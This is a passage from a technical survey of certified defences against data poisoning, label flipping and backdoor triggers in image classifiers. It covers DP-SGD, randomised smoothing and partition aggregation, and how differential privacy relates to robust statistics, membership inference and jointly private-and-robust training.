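The new accounting tracks these chances for each way of splitting R changes into additions and removals. For each split, it compares two mixtures of Gaussians. The components of the first are centred on 0, 1, 2 and so on, according to how many of the removed examples landed in the batch. Those of the second are centred on 0, −1, −2 and so on, according to how many of the added examples did. Software then composes these pairs over all the training steps to produce a privacy profile for each split, which the method converts into a limit on the vote. Checking the splits separately gives a larger certificate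 than merging them into one profile first. For DP-SGD the result is tight, meaning that no better certificate follows from the votes and the sampling procedure alone.

For the large noise and small batches in the experiments, the paper notes that a step behaves much like adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation z/γ. This gives a convenient estimate. If training makes E passes over the data, R changes shift the whole run by about

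μ = R · √(Eγ)/z

standard deviations. With z = 3, an average batch of 128 and eight passes over CIFAR-10, μ is about 0.048 per changed example. A vote of 99% against 1% can withstand a shift of 2.33, so it certifies a little under 50 additions or removals. After 15 passes it certifies only about 35, because each further pass gives the poisoned examples more chances to act.

### Noise on the labels

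Other certificates randomise the training data instead of the training algorithm. One option is to add Gaussian noise to every training image, but the certified distance then has to cover the changes to all the images together. Levine and Feizi (2020) report in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that the largest certificate of this kind, on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, covered a change equal to two pixels.

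Attackers who can change only labels are easier to stop. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label with probability q, train a classifier, and take the majority vote over all possible random flips. For two labels and a majority share of p, the prediction survives up to

r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)))

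adversarial flips. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many. The random flipping makes the procedure differentially private with respect to the labels, with ε = ln((1 − q)/q) for each one.

Sampling can't show that a vote is lopsided enough for this formula to be useful. At q = 0.12, even 100,000 unanimous classifiers would certify only two flips, and certifying 175 flips would require the losing label to receive less than one part in 10²³⁰ of the vote.

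Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by fixing the image features in advance, without using the labels, and fitting only a linear classifier by least squares. Its output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on those labels. A formula can therefore bound the effect of random label flips, so the certificate needs no sampling and has no failure probability.

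With q = 0.12, the method certified the correct label for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 label flips. On a smaller task, telling dogs from fish with 1,800 training images, 23 flips were enough to change an undefended model's answer for more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier certified 81.3% of the test images against 23 flips. The certificate holds only if the attacker leaves the images unchanged and the features come from a trustworthy source.

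### Splitting the training set

Levine and Feizi certify against arbitrary changes to training examples by limiting how many classifiers one example can affect. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) assigns each training example to one of N parts, trains a separate network on each part and takes a vote. The assignment depends only on the example. For images, it is the sum of the pixel values modulo N. An attacker who adds or removes one example therefore changes one part and at most one vote.

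A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If 60 of 100 networks answer "frog" and 25 answer "lorry", the gap is 35, and the label is safe against any 17 additions or removals. Altering an example can change two votes, because the example may leave one part and join another, so the label is safe against only eight alterations. The guarantee has no failure probability if training is deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

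In smoothing terms, DPA is ablation applied to the training set, since each voting model is trained on only a small part of it. Picking one of the N parts at random and discarding the rest is (0, R/N)-differentially private when R parts change, and the vote-gap rule follows from that.

More parts allow a larger possible gap but leave each network less to learn from:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of test images |
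|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST can be split into 3,000 parts because a model can learn something about handwritten digits from the 20 images in each. Learning to classify photographs takes far more images per part. Nine changes to CIFAR-10 are less than 0.02% of its training set, and they cover only four altered images, since altering an image counts as two changes.

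If the attacker can change only labels, every network can learn features from all the unlabelled images and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved on DPA by using each example to train several networks according to a fixed plan, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) improved on both methods. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate classification takes at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Small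 certificates on CIFAR-10 would then mainly reflect how many images a network needs, and enlarging them would require networks that learn from fewer images.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the adversary also adds a trigger to the test image. DPA's certificate applies to any test input, with or without a trigger, but it only guarantees the label that cleanly trained networks would give that input. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on a clean model. A trigger that is also an adversarial example can fool the clean networks without any poisoning.

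*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* removes this condition by adding Gaussian noise to the test image as well. Each vote now comes from a network chosen at random, applied to a noisy copy of the image. If f is the trade-off function of the image noise and the attacker has corrupted R of the N parts, the trade-off function of the combination is

(1 − R/N) · f(t/(1 − R/N)),

and zero once t exceeds 1 − R/N.

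The formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose σ = 0.5, A has 99% of the vote at the original image, and the attacker corrupts 10 of 100 parts. In the worst case, those ten networks all voted for A and now all vote against it. The original 1% of wrong votes must then come from the other 90 networks, whose error rate is 1/90, or 1.11%. To keep half of the total vote, A needs 50/90, or 55.6%, of the votes from these networks. The Gaussian argument allows a shift of

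r = 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9889) − Φ⁻¹(0.5556)) = 0.5 × (2.287 − 0.140) = 1.073,

compared with 1.163 without poisoning. For other numbers of corrupted parts, and for a weaker vote, the radius is:

| Corrupted parts out of 100 | Radius if A has 99% | Radius if A has 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.163 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 1.073 | 0.146 |
| 25 | 0.893 | none |
| 40 | 0.580 | none |
| 49 | 0 | none |

Ten corrupted parts reduce the radius only slightly when the vote is nearly unanimous, but by almost half when 70% of the votes agree. Networks each trained on a hundredth of the data are unlikely to agree 99% of the time when classifying noisy versions of difficult photographs.

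In the theorem, replacing an example counts as one change. This is correct if the new version stays in the same part, but DPA's usual assignment can put it in a different one, and then a single replacement can corrupt two parts.

The certified radius is also too small to cover most of the triggers that attackers use. Even turning a single pixel from black to white makes an ℓ2 change of 1.73, which exceeds the certified 1.073. For such a trigger, DPA alone may be more useful, despite its condition about clean models.

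DP-SGD can replace partitioning in the joint certificate. Under the Gaussian estimate, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts from poisoning and from the trigger. A 99% vote allows a total shift of 2.33 standard deviations. Changing twenty CIFAR-10 training examples causes a shift of 0.95, which leaves 2.12 for changes to the image, so the vote still certifies a radius of 1.06 at σ = 0.5.

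The paper also considers an attacker who slightly alters up to R training images, each by a limited ℓ2 distance. Its defence adds noise to the training images, and its theorem multiplies the privacy profile of DP-SGD by the chance that this noise fails to hide the alteration. That factor appears to be too small when R is above one. If the noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the attacker moves one image by 0.2, the factor is 0.38. Moving 25 images by 0.2 each makes the joint shift five times as long, so the factor should be 0.99. The theorem uses 0.38 in both cases, so it seems to hold only if the distance limit applies to all the alterations together. This resembles the mistake that the paper corrects in Liu and colleagues' analysis.

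### Many models for a few examples

The network in the 2026 experiments had 18 layers and was trained first on ImageNet, then on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and z = 3. The main comparison was between eight passes of DP-SGD and DPA with 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. The new accounting gave higher certified accuracy than the Rényi version. By the estimate above, though, a vote of 99% covers only about 50 additions or removals on either dataset, or roughly 0.1% of the training set. With 100 parts, DPA can't certify more than 50 under any vote.

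The vote over DP-SGD runs also has to be estimated by sampling, and each sample is a trained model. At the usual failure probability of 0.001, 100 unanimous models would certify about 30 changes to CIFAR-10, and 1,000 would certify about 50. Each DP-SGD run in these experiments made eight passes over the training set, using 50 randomly varied copies of every image, so it processed the equivalent of 400 copies of the training set. The entire DPA ensemble processed about as many, because each of its networks made up to 400 passes over its own part of the data. Certifying with 1,000 private models therefore takes on the order of a thousand times the training computation of DPA.

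Some of this computation is manageable because the models can be trained in parallel and reused for every test image, whereas noise on the input requires new samples for each image. But as with reused noise patterns, one unlucky set of models could make many certificates false at once. The operator also has to keep all the models and run them on each input, because the guarantee would not hold if only one were released.

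Starting from a network trained on ImageNet helps because the network needs fewer new examples to learn the task. But the certificate covers only changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set. Someone who tampered with the ImageNet photographs or the downloaded weights could affect every model in the vote without changing any of the data the certificate covers.

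## Is a private model robust, and a robust model private?

Privacy and robustness both limit how much an output depends on a small part of the input, but whether one implies the other depends on which input the attacker changes. If the attacker corrupts records in a dataset and the output is a statistic computed from them, such as a median, each property can be converted into the other with a known loss. If the attacker alters a photograph that a trained network is about to classify, neither property implies the other.

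### A private estimate tolerates some corrupted records

Robust statistics dates from the 1960s and studies estimators that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. In its strictest model, an adversary sees the whole sample and replaces some of the records with anything. One false salary can move the mean of a payroll arbitrarily far, but it hardly moves the median. Dwork and Lei (2009) pointed out in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones.

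Group privacy is enough to show that a private procedure is robust. Suppose an ε-differentially private procedure estimates an average income and misses the true value by more than $1,000 with probability β. These misses form a set of outputs, so differential privacy limits how much their probability can grow when records change. After an adversary changes k records, the procedure misses by that much with probability at most e^(kε) · β. If ε is 0.5 and β is one in a million, changing 20 records raises this limit to 2.2%.

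Twenty records are only 0.2% of a dataset of 10,000, and robust statisticians usually want their methods to tolerate corruption of a fixed share, such as 1%. For the failure probability to be 2% after 1% of the records (100) change, it would have to start at about 4 in 10²⁴. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) state the general rule in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that a private procedure tolerates a corrupted share of about ln(1/β)/(εn), where n is the number of records. Tolerating a fixed share therefore requires a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with n.

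Randomised algorithms are usually made more reliable by running them several times, but each extra run of a private procedure leaks more about the data. Georgiev and Hopkins observe that the best private procedures for many basic statistical problems reach tiny failure probabilities without repetition, so they are automatically robust. The δ in the privacy guarantee must also be tiny. In the example with 20 changed records, δ = 0.00001 raises the limit on the failure probability from 2.2% to 36%.

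The theorem also shows that some private estimates are hard to compute. A fast private algorithm with a very small failure probability would also be a fast robust algorithm, so if no fast robust algorithm exists, no such private algorithm does either. Georgiev and Hopkins apply this to learning parities, where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of certain yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that fast private learners need more examples than slow ones when failures must be very rare.

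Later work uses this argument routinely. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) studies data in which each person contributes several records. It derives a limit on fast private estimation from a conjectured limit on fast robust estimation, and the derived limit matches the privacy term in the bound for its own method.

### Making a robust estimate private

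The median is robust, but it is not differentially private because it is deterministic. The conversion from a robust estimator to a private one scores each candidate answer by the number of records that would have to change for the estimator to return it. It then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2). *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Asi and Duchi, 2020) applies this method to the median.

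Suppose a firm has 1,001 employees whose salaries are spaced $100 apart, from zero to $100,000. The median is $50,000. To make $51,000 the median, someone would have to change at least ten salaries, for example by raising the ten that run from $50,000 to $50,900 to at least $51,000. The score of $51,000 is therefore 10. In general, the score is the number of salaries between the candidate and the median, counting the median itself.

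At ε = 0.5, a score of 10 gives a weight of e^(−2.5), or 0.082, compared with 1 for a score of zero. $60,000 has a score of 100 and a weight of about one in 70 billion. To draw an answer, the computer sorts the salaries, which divides the range into intervals of equal score. It picks a score with probability proportional to the score's weight times the total width of the intervals with that score, then picks a random value from those intervals. The result is within $1,200 of the true median 95% of the time.

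The draw is private because replacing one salary changes every score by at most 1. Each weight and their total then change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The Laplace mechanism would be useless here. Its noise must cover the worst possible payroll, in which 501 people earn nothing and 500 earn $100,000. Raising one of the zero salaries to $100,000 moves the median from zero to $100,000, so at ε = 0.5 the noise needs a scale of $200,000. Asi and Duchi also compared the scoring method with the smooth Laplace mechanism, an older method that adapts its noise to the data. On the salaries of all University of California employees, the scoring method's error was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, and its privacy guarantee was stronger, with δ = 0.

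The same recipe works for any robust estimator. The drawn answer almost always has a low score, so changing only a few records would make the estimator return it. A robust estimator stays close to the truth when a few records change, so the drawn answer must be close to the truth too. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, prove that the private error is at most four times the robust error if the estimator tolerates

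k = (2/ε) · (d · ln(R/a + 1) + ln(1/β))

changed records. Here d is the number of quantities to estimate, R limits the size of the answer, and a is an error small enough not to matter. The chance of failure is at most 2β, where β is now the failure probability of the robust estimator.

For a single quantity with a limited range, the two conversions give nearly matching error bounds. Asi and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the smallest error any ε-private method can guarantee is within a constant factor of the smallest error any method can guarantee when an adversary changes about ln(n)/ε records. The two guarantees have somewhat different failure probabilities.

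### What the conversion costs

The formula gives a much larger k when there are many quantities to estimate. With ε = 0.5, β = 0.001 and R/a = 1,000, estimating one quantity requires an estimator that tolerates 55 changed records, while estimating 100 requires one that tolerates about 2,800. Those are 0.6% and 28% of a dataset of 10,000 records.

This cost is often unavoidable. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found the same conversion independently and analysed it more finely, using how fast the estimator's error grows with the share of corrupted records. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, they need about

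d/a² + d/(aε) + d · ln(R)/ε

records, where a is now the target error. This is the best possible up to constant factors. With d = 100, a = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 10,000, 2,000 and about 1,400. The first is necessary even without privacy, so in this case privacy adds about a third.

The general conversion can also require more records than necessary. If the goal is to estimate each coordinate of the mean accurately, rather than to keep the total ℓ2 error small, Hopkins and colleagues show that fewer records are enough, but their proof uses properties of the estimator beyond its robustness.

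The method also needs the limit R when δ is zero, because the weights would have no finite total if the answer could be any number. Allowing a nonzero δ removes this restriction, but the estimator then has to be stable around every dataset it accepts, including unusual ones, because privacy has to hold for all datasets.

Dwork and Lei had already handled unusual datasets by testing for them. Their method for the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, counts how many records would have to change to move the answer out of a narrow band. It adds Laplace noise to that count and releases a noisy answer only if the result is above (ln n)² + 1, which is about 86 for 10,000 records. Otherwise it tries once more with shifted bands, and declines to answer if that also fails. Asi and colleagues report that using this approach as a general conversion increases the error by a factor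 of about 1/ε.

Computation is the other obstacle. For the median, finding the scores takes little more than sorting the data. For most estimators, finding them means searching every dataset an adversary could have produced. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this search for the mean and covariance of normal distributions by basing the score on a sequence of optimisation problems solvable in polynomial time. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses both the slow and fast forms of the conversion to build private estimators, and the reverse conversion to prove limits on fast private estimators.

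In these theorems, "robust" means close to the truth, whereas a certificate for a classifier guarantees that the output doesn't change. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) show how different the two can be in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. Ignoring constant factors, the median of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is within about 0.01 of the truth both before and after an adversary changes one record. The usual robustness guarantee therefore allows the median to move by about 0.01, but it moves by only about 0.0001.

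Iverson and colleagues also prove that estimates of many quantities can't be this steady. If an adversary changes a share η of the n records, an estimate of d quantities with the best possible accuracy must sometimes move by at least about η + √(ηd/n). For one changed record in 10,000 and d = 100, that is about 0.001.

### Why this fails for altered photographs

In all these theorems, the adversary corrupts the same records that privacy protects. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead leaves the training data alone and changes a few pixels of a new image. DP-SGD doesn't limit how much those pixels affect the prediction. PixelDP could use privacy against evasion only because it treated the test image itself as the database.

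Two extreme cases show that neither property guarantees the other. A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network is perfectly private, with ε = 0. But that network might label pictures by whether the sum of their brightness values is odd or even, so changing one value by one step would change the label. A classifier that labels every picture "frog" is perfectly robust, but its file could hold copies of the training photographs in weights that never affect the answer.

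### Attacks on privately trained networks

Since logic doesn't settle how robust a private network is, researchers have measured it. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small network on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD. The private version had ε below 5 at δ = 0.000001. They then ran projected gradient descent for 40 steps, with a limit on the change to each pixel, and also tested both networks on digits with fog and other ordinary corruptions. The accuracies were:

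| Test | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Attack, up to 0.1 per pixel | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| Attack, up to 0.2 per pixel | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Attack, up to 0.3 per pixel | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Fog | 91.6% | 27.0% |
| Average over 31 corruptions | 90.7% | 74.7% |

The networks' accuracies were 2.6 points apart before any attack, and the weakest attack widened the gap to almost 20 points. At the largest attack size both networks failed almost completely, so comparing them there is not very informative. By a linear approximation, the average ℓ2 distance from a test image to the nearest decision boundary was 1.65 for the private network and 1.97 for the ordinary one. Both the noise and the clipping in DP-SGD seemed to contribute to the private network's weakness, since adding more noise and clipping more tightly each made the one-step gradient attack more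 effective.

In 2021, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger also found that private training could make networks easier to attack. They warned that such training can mask gradients, so a network may resist gradient-based attacks without being robust.

Clipping is a plausible reason why private training can make a network less robust. Rare and difficult training examples tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping shrinks theirs most and the network learns less from them. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) found that a private network's error was extremely sensitive to small input changes on one group of test digits, a pattern they didn't see with ordinary training. Private training may also have to stop before the decision boundaries have settled, because each step uses some of the privacy budget.

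With well-tuned training, the disadvantage of private networks is less consistent. Wu and colleagues trained private networks that converged well and then smoothed them at σ = 0.25. None of these networks had been trained on noisy images. On handwritten digits, the private network certified 88.3% of test images at radius 0.25, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the private network was slightly behind, with 53.2% against 55.5%. Both did very badly on CIFAR-10, where the private network certified 3.3% and the ordinary one 9.5%.

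These results don't contradict those of Tursynbek and colleagues, because one experiment attacks the bare network and the other measures how often it gives the right label under random noise. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of private training on robustness depends on the data and the training settings.

### Robust networks that reveal their training data

In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training set. The usual clue is that models are more confident about examples they were trained on. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal reported that adversarially trained networks leaked more information about membership than ordinary ones.

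Adversarial training aims to make a network give the correct label throughout a ball around each training image. A large network may learn to do this for its training images but not for new ones. An attacker can then compare the network's responses to altered versions of an image and use them, along with its confidence, to infer whether the image was in the training set. Smoothing the finished network doesn't remove the source of this leak, because the votes still come from the same weights.

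### Training for both guarantees

A model must be trained with DP-SGD and then smoothed to be both differentially private and certifiably robust. Smoothing post-processes the trained weights, so it leaves the privacy guarantee for the training data unchanged, even with 100,000 noisy copies per image.

A smoothed network is difficult to train privately because it has to train on noisy images, and every extra copy of a training example gives that example another way to influence the weights. Wu and colleagues describe three earlier systems that dealt with this in complicated ways. Secure-SGD, which Phan and colleagues published in 2019, combines PixelDP with a version of DP-SGD that adds different amounts of noise to different parts of the gradient. Their 2020 system, StoBatch, trains a private auto-encoder to reconstruct the images, then trains the classifier on the reconstructions together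 with adversarial examples. TransDenoiser, which Tang and colleagues published in 2022, puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier.

DP-CERT, the method in *Augment then Smooth*, changes ordinary DP-SGD much less:

1. For each training example in the batch, make a few noisy copies and keep the original.
2. Compute the gradient for every version and average them.
3. Clip the average to length C.
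4. Add up the clipped averages and continue as in ordinary DP-SGD.

Averaging the gradients (step 2) before clipping (step 3) reduces the noise needed for privacy. With four noisy copies and the original, clipping each gradient separately would let one example move the sum by up to 5C, so the same privacy would require five times as much noise. Clipping the average limits the movement to C, however many copies there are. The copies can also be adversarial examples, and the training loss can include extra terms that encourage consistent predictions.

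At ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, with smoothing noise of σ = 0.25, Wu and colleagues got these results. The certified columns are for radius 0.25:

| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy without smoothing | CIFAR-10, certified | Fashion-MNIST, certified | Handwritten digits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% | 55.5% | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% | 53.2% | 88.3% |
| DP-CERT, random noise | 87.6% | 41.8% | 75.8% | 95.7% |
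| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 87.9% | 44.3% | 75.9% | 96.0% |

Nearly all the gain comes from training the network on noisy images. Adversarial copies and extra loss terms added little, although both had helped in training without privacy, so Wu and colleagues recommend plain random noise for networks trained from scratch. Varying the number of copies made hardly any difference on Fashion-MNIST.

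The paper's main claim is an increase of up to 2.5 times in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the best earlier private method, TransDenoiser. The gains are largest at large radii. The exact factor is unclear, because the paper also reports an improvement of more than 250% at a radius of 0.7, which would mean at least 3.5 times the accuracy. Wu and colleagues could not run the earlier systems, so they copied those results from the TransDenoiser paper, and the methods start from different pretrained networks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the training method.

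Even the best private network certifies fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25. With more smoothing noise, it certifies fewer at this radius, 35.5% at σ = 0.5 and 25.4% at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues certified 61% at the same radius in 2019, without privacy or pretraining on ImageNet. The table doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because the ordinary network in its first row never trained on noisy images.

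The privacy guarantee is also modest. At ε = 3, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular photograph was in the training set could become about 95% sure that it was. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only the images used for fine-tuning, not the ImageNet photographs used for pre-training.
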